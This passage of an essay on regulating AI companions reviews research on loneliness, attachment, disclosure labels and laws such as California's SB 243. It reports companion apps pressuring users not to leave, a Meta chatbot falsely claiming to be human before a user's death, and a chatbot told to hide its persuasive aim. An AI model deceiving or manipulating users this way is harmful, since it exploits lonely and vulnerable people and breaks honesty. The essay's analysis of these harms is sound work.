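The team then followed people for a week. Of those who completed it, 314 talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day and 362 only reported how lonely they felt. Each conversation lowered loneliness by about 6 points on average. But loneliness also gradually fell over the week in the group that had no chatbot, so the study is better evidence of relief after each conversation than of a lasting change.

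Another experiment, with 1,381 people, compared a warm companion with a formal assistant built on the same model. The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1, and the difference depended mostly on how much people felt heard. If the simulated warmth provides most of the relief, a law based on the broad reading of Pasquale's rule, which would ban simulating warmth, would remove most of that relief.

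Chatbots have done less well in longer trials with stronger comparisons. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) had 296 first-semester students text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted each other became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people.

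These findings are compatible, because a conversation can make someone feel better for the evening and leave her just as lonely two weeks later. The temporary relief may still be worth having.

The UBC result also weakens Bloom's argument from scarcity. The students kept one another company, and nobody had to pay for a professional listener. There are many lonely people, so pairing them up might help many of them. It would do little for the woman with dementia whom others find hard to talk to. She remains the best case for AI companions, and we can learn little about her from studies of students and online survey participants.

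### What companions do when users say goodbye

Pasquale's charge of manipulation has firmer support. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. The model GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two coders checked the replies for pressure to stay, such as guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or a description of the companion grabbing the user's arm.

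Such pressure appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. It never appeared in replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them. It is unclear from the audit whether the other companies intended these replies or their models had learned them from human writing. Under the second law the companies would be responsible either way.

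The researchers next tried the tactics on 1,161 American adults who knew they were talking to an AI. After 15 minutes, each participant sent a farewell and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite one. On average, those who got the polite goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages, while those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

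Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra time, and many people answered out of politeness. When a chatbot said it feared being left alone, one participant who was trying to leave reassured it, "You have been more than enough." In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the user said goodbye, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to go.

A minute or so is a small loss, and a defender of companions could expect the worst apps to lose users to competitors. In a later experiment, manipulative farewells did make people more inclined to quit an app and criticize it. Needy and coercive messages provoked the strongest reaction, but hinting at "one more thing" kept people chatting most effectively and annoyed few of them. Competition might therefore eliminate the crude tactics but leave the most effective one.

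This experiment is the clearest evidence that the narrow reading is too weak for companions, because the manipulation worked even though every participant had the disclosure required under that reading. But the evidence does not fully support the broad reading. A regulator could forbid companions to obstruct a goodbye and still allow them to be warm during the conversation.

### Attachment and heavy use

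Kirk and her colleagues came closest to testing the design features that the broad reading would restrict. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. The warm versions made jokes, simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experience. Each of the 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

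At first the warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who talked to the warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew over the month while their sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that can precede dependence. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

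An average difference of 6 points is far from addiction, and people are also sad to part from friends. Kirk and her colleagues answer that in a healthy friendship attachment deepens along with understanding, whereas in their study the two diverged. Their results also suggest that companies will misjudge their users if they train models on users' first impressions, since warmth appeals to people most at the start.

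Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions and fell with the most effusive, so making the machine more human does not always make the results worse. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

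For a given amount of use, people who used the expressive voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, and slightly less lonely. If humanlike design were the main cause of harm, one would expect the opposite. But these advantages faded with heavier use, and people spent the most time with the expressive voice, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence.

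Newspapers and critics often cite a different result from this trial. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it, and less social with other people, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for their starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socializing. But the researchers did not set how long each person talked, so some people may have talked more because their month was going badly. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how four weeks of ChatGPT affected people overall.

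### Time with other people

It is harder to show that AI companions displace human relationships. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warn that loneliness may have led them to the AI, the AI may have affected their social lives, or something else may explain both.

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. After accounting for time with people, the researchers found no significant link between chatbot involvement and well-being.

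Pasquale's argument predicts this pattern, but the associations are weak. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and that difference in time was associated with well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The team measured chatbot use and time with people at the same follow-up, so the survey can't establish which changed first. The same figures could have arisen if people used the chatbot more after their friends moved away.

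In the best test so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the comparison group, for one day. A browser extension blocked the sites. Relative to the comparison group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Some participants said they had asked family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

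One reason for caution is that participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel more sociable. Another is that more people dropped out of the comparison group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). Still, because participants were assigned to groups at random, the result can't be explained by lonelier people choosing to use more AI.

The experiment supports Pasquale on displacement but complicates the argument for his second law. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. An assistant that finds a recipe doesn't simulate affection, but it can still replace a phone call to one's mother. If people have less contact with each other because assistants are useful, a ban on simulated feeling would leave much of the displacement in place. The case for such a ban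 needs evidence that companions displace more human contact than plain assistants do, which a trial could test by comparing the two directly.

### Feeling heard

In the experiment with the warm companion, De Freitas and colleagues measured whether people felt heard by asking them to rate statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion averaged 71 out of 100. If Bloom and Pasquale are right about chatbots, the quoted statement is false, however strongly people agree with it. The rating measures how the conversation felt, so a higher one would not refute Pasquale's claim, which is about what care is.

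Some related claims can be tested. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that people value empathy partly because it indicates how close someone is to them and how committed that person will be in future. A friend who listens for an hour tonight is more likely to drive you to the hospital next month. Sympathy that takes no effort to produce is less informative, which may be why people value a kind message less when they believe AI has edited it. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* predicts that people will stop asking one another for empathy and stop giving it. Researchers could test this by following companion users for several years and counting how many people they can call on in an emergency and how many can call on them.

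For the woman with dementia, such a count may already be close to zero. Bloom and Pasquale agree that the chatbot does not care about her. Bloom thinks her pleasure in the conversation justifies providing it, while Pasquale would ask why no person is there.

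## Whether disclosure is enough or some designs should be banned

Disclosure matters because people can't tell machines from humans unaided in short text conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then say which was the person. The participants were 284 students and online workers, who played 1,023 games. Interrogators identified GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

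That figure depended on the instructions. Jones and Bergen had told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only a brief instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games, not significantly more than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Someone had to design the persona, so a rule that binds builders and deployers fits the case. But designing one takes little skill. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish version of the test with 36 games, the model passed after writing its own role prompt from the description given to the human players.

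More time doesn't help much either. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added fifteen-minute games, and interrogators picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. People who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots did no better than the rest. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, which would be rude in an ordinary conversation with a stranger.

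Jones and Bergen expect the worst harms where people don't know they are dealing with an AI. Claypool (2026) describes such a case in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had recently had a stroke, was talking with a Meta chatbot that insisted it was a real person and gave him an address in New York. He fell on the way there and died. Even the narrow reading of Pasquale's second law forbids a company to let its chatbot claim to be human.

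### What a label changes

One experiment suggests that disclosure can greatly reduce a company's sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

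In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to exploit the other. Each participant played against a person or a bot, and the researchers lied to about half of them about which it was. The bot was better than people at keeping its partner cooperating, but only when the partner thought it was human. Disclosure lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. Players also cooperated less with humans they believed were bots, so they were reacting to the label as well as to how their partner played. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as human, but this made no difference.

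Companies can call these losses the cost of honesty. Pasquale's argument about Google's telephone assistant suggests that they are sales companies had gained by deception, since customers were patient because they thought they were talking to a person. Both descriptions can be true of the same lost sale. Luo and colleagues favor the first. They found that customers who were told they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was as competent as an undisclosed bot. But that competence was in selling, and the number of purchases doesn't show whether the buyers were better off.

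The game is better evidence that disclosure has a real downside, since players who cooperated more also tended to earn more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues nevertheless say that the people who deal with the machines should decide whether the machines disclose what they are. They add that a bot can't ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to the deception in advance, as a general policy. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen.

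The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a jury knows there is a screen. If the public agreed to let some AI callers pose as human, people would trust human callers less, as Pasquale's comparison with counterfeit money implies. Mittelstadt, responding to the study in Nature Middle East (2019), hoped that society would "default to a right to know in most situations".

These results are also dated, because many people have since become used to talking to machines. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale, and those who saw a prominent AI label moved about as far, 13.1 points. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions,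 including the order to conceal its goal, and moved only 6.3 points.

The label failed because people already knew the information in it. In every group, including the one without a label, at least 98% of people knew that they had talked to an AI. They had also learned that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy. This matters for Pasquale's fourth law, on naming owners, because knowing roughly who was behind the chatbot didn't protect people much, whereas reading its instructions did. The campaign had no name, though, so a notice that named a sponsor people distrusted might do more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect could fade as people get used to such notices, and that a company could lie in them.

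A label still changes how people respond when they would otherwise mistake an AI for a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) gave German students answers to personal questions, with the answers written by either other people or a language model. When students thought they were reading a person's answers, the model's answers to the more intimate questions made them feel closer to their partner than the human answers did. An AI label reduced the closeness but did not remove it. The exchange lasted 15 minutes and the students had just met their supposed partner, so the study is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same AI companion for a year.

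### Whether reminders help

Some laws require chatbots to repeat the disclosure, as Pasquale has suggested. Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's statements about its nature affect how people see it. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans who saw simulated conversations liked chatbots less, and had less cognitive trust in them (roughly, confidence in their competence), when the chatbots described themselves as AI. But these people were judging conversations and had no attachment to the chatbots, so the results may not apply to users who do.

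The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminders will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot companion. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their opinion paper of February 2026. They argue that people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment instead of weakening it. It could also hurt someone who feels that the chatbot is her only support. At worst, they fear, a user might want to die to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in his last message before his suicide.

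They have no trial of reminders to support this, and one message can't establish how common the danger is. They want to find out when to send reminders and when to hold them back, not to abolish them. Their argument is a good objection to a fixed timer, which may go off in the middle of a crisis, but not to telling people at the start that they are talking to an AI.

### What the laws require

The table compares five sets of rules. Its last three columns apply Pasquale's ideas to laws that he did not write.

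| Law and status | What users must learn | Limits on design | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Fourth law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law of 2018, in force since July 2019 | That a bot is a bot, if it would otherwise deceive them to make a sale or influence a vote | None | Partly | No | No |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | That a companion is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always, with a reminder every three hours | Measures against self-harm content, and against sexual content for minors | Yes | No | No |
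| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | That they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Yes | No | No |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act, in force for chatbots since August 2026 | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | None | Yes | No | No |
| China's rules on humanlike AI services, as drafted in December 2025 | That they are dealing with AI, with further reminders after two hours or at signs of dependence | No design that aims to replace social contact or cause dependence; no obstacles to leaving | Yes | Partly | No |

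California's older law is the narrowest, since it doesn't cover chatbots that only provide companionship. The newer one, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features". The broad reading would restrict these features, but the law lets companies keep them and uses them only to decide which products it covers.

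SB 243 requires disclosure to adults only when a reasonable person would be misled. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test and suggests that companies disclose anyway. The EU's exception for obvious cases raises a similar problem. Frei and Sparzynski's *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (2025) points out that someone who builds her own companion on an app plainly knows that it is artificial, so the law may not require any notice. On the narrow reading, this isn't a defect, because she isn't mistaken about anything that reading covers.

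California's legislature considered going further. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required reminders for everyone and reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging users to engage more. Neither provision survived in the enacted law. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a new set of laws in September 2026 to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. Session limits restrict how much a child uses a chatbot, but they don't stop it from pretending to love the child.

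None of the five requires a chatbot to tell users who owns it. A separate EU regulation on political advertising comes closer to Pasquale's fourth law because it requires advertisements to name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it doesn't cover chatbots.

### A companion that says "I miss you"

Public Citizen's model state law, which Claypool's report reprints, would regulate the design itself by forbidding companies to offer minors chatbots with "human-like features". A chatbot has such a feature if it behaves in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe it is conveying humanity, sentience, emotions or desires. It also has one if it impersonates a real person or tries to build an emotional relationship with the user, for example through excessive praise or by offering more intimacy for more money. The law would still allow generic politeness and encouragement.

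Companies would have to verify ages and could offer minors a version without these features. Minors could not use products that function mainly as companions, except therapy chatbots that have passed clinical trials and that a licensed professional prescribes.

Suppose a 15-year-old opens her companion app after three days away. A banner reads "This is an AI, not a person", and she believes it. The first message is "I miss you". If the company also sends the required reminders, it has met the disclosure rules in California, New York and Europe. But it has probably broken the model law twice, because the message suggests an emotion and expresses attachment. It could owe $2,500, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. The model law would allow "Welcome back" as an ordinary formality.

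If the user is 30, the model law's ban doesn't apply. The message would still violate Pasquale's second law, read broadly, but he also wants the law to respect what adults choose in their private lives. On this point, the model law is closer to his position than a ban for everyone would be.

Frei and Sparzynski describe an intermediate option, a North Carolina bill that would make AI companions disclose that they are statistical models and don't feel emotions such as love. The 15-year-old would then see "This AI has no feelings" above "I miss you". This corrects the false belief that the AI has feelings, which the ordinary banner doesn't, so it deals with deceptive anthropomorphism better than any of the disclosure laws in the table. But the company would still be using one message to correct another, and it would be simpler not to send "I miss you". The case for the intermediate option is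 stronger for adults, who may want the fiction and are entitled to know that it is fiction.

### Which traits to forbid

Critics of design rules can fairly ask which traits count as human. Language is one, and a chatbot can't work without it. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators judged their partners by typos, slang and tone, and some took ELIZA for a person because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. People's ideas of what is human change with the machines they meet, so a list of forbidden traits would soon be out of date.

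The model law avoids much of this difficulty because it focuses on what the chatbot claims or suggests about itself. "I miss you" implies a feeling however slang changes. Fiction is harder to judge. If a teenager asks a chatbot to write a scene in which a soldier tells his wife he misses her, no reasonable person would think the software misses anyone. The answer is less clear if the teenager plays the wife and the scene goes on for months. Courts would have to draw a line, as they do with other reasonable-person tests, including the one in SB 243.

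A rule about traits can also miss conduct that does more harm. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on farewells, the tactic that kept people longest was a promise of "one more thing", which needs no display of affection. The Chinese draft addresses this more directly by forbidding companies to obstruct users who want to leave. Such a rule is easier to enforce than a ban on simulated feeling, since an inspector can test compliance by saying goodbye, and it seems the better place to start for adults.

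Making a chatbot less warm can also do harm. Public Citizen warns legislators that sudden changes to chatbots have set off mental health crises in dependent users, and it recommends a gradual transition for children who already rely on them.

### Free speech

In the United States, a law banning chatbots from saying "I miss you" would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts generally accept a duty to disclose plain facts about a product more readily than a ban on particular words. A disclosure law is therefore legally safer, even where it is less effective.

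Pasquale opposes treating automated output like human speech. In his essay "Preventing a Posthuman Law of Freedom of Expression", he argues that this freedom exists for people and should not be extended to machines. The argument works against a company that claims rights on behalf of its chatbot. It is weaker against users, who are people and may have a right to hear what the chatbot produces, much as they have a right to read an anonymous pamphlet.

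Both arguments came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the case proceed. She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also let claims go forward about defects in the app's design, rather than about ideas expressed in the conversations.

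The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It is a preliminary decision by one trial judge and doesn't decide whether a legislature may forbid a simulated emotion. Her distinction does suggest that age checks, session limits and an unobstructed exit would be easier to defend than a ban on "I miss you", because they concern how the product works, while the ban depends on the meaning of the words.

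Lawsuits can change products without settling the law. Knox and colleagues say that suits over AI companions face significant legal hurdles, but report that Character.AI responded to lawsuits and bad publicity by deciding to bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. None of the disclosure laws would have required the company to go that far.

### Who should decide

All the American laws in the table are state laws. Claypool reports that the industry's allies in Congress have tried to block states from passing rules stronger than federal ones, and that President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to sue states that try to regulate AI. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, but if it required only a label, it could prevent states from testing whether design rules work.

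SB 243 lacks the expert agency that Pasquale wants behind a broad statute. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will collect annual reports from July 2027, but the law doesn't let the office write rules for companions. Users who have suffered an injury can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Judges will therefore decide what a reasonable person would believe about a chatbot, one case at a time and after the harm. A licensing agency of the kind that Malgieri and Pasquale propose could decide before a product went on sale. It could refuse a companion that tells teenagers it misses them and still permit a supervised trial for people with dementia, although Malgieri and Pasquale don't apply their proposal this way themselves.
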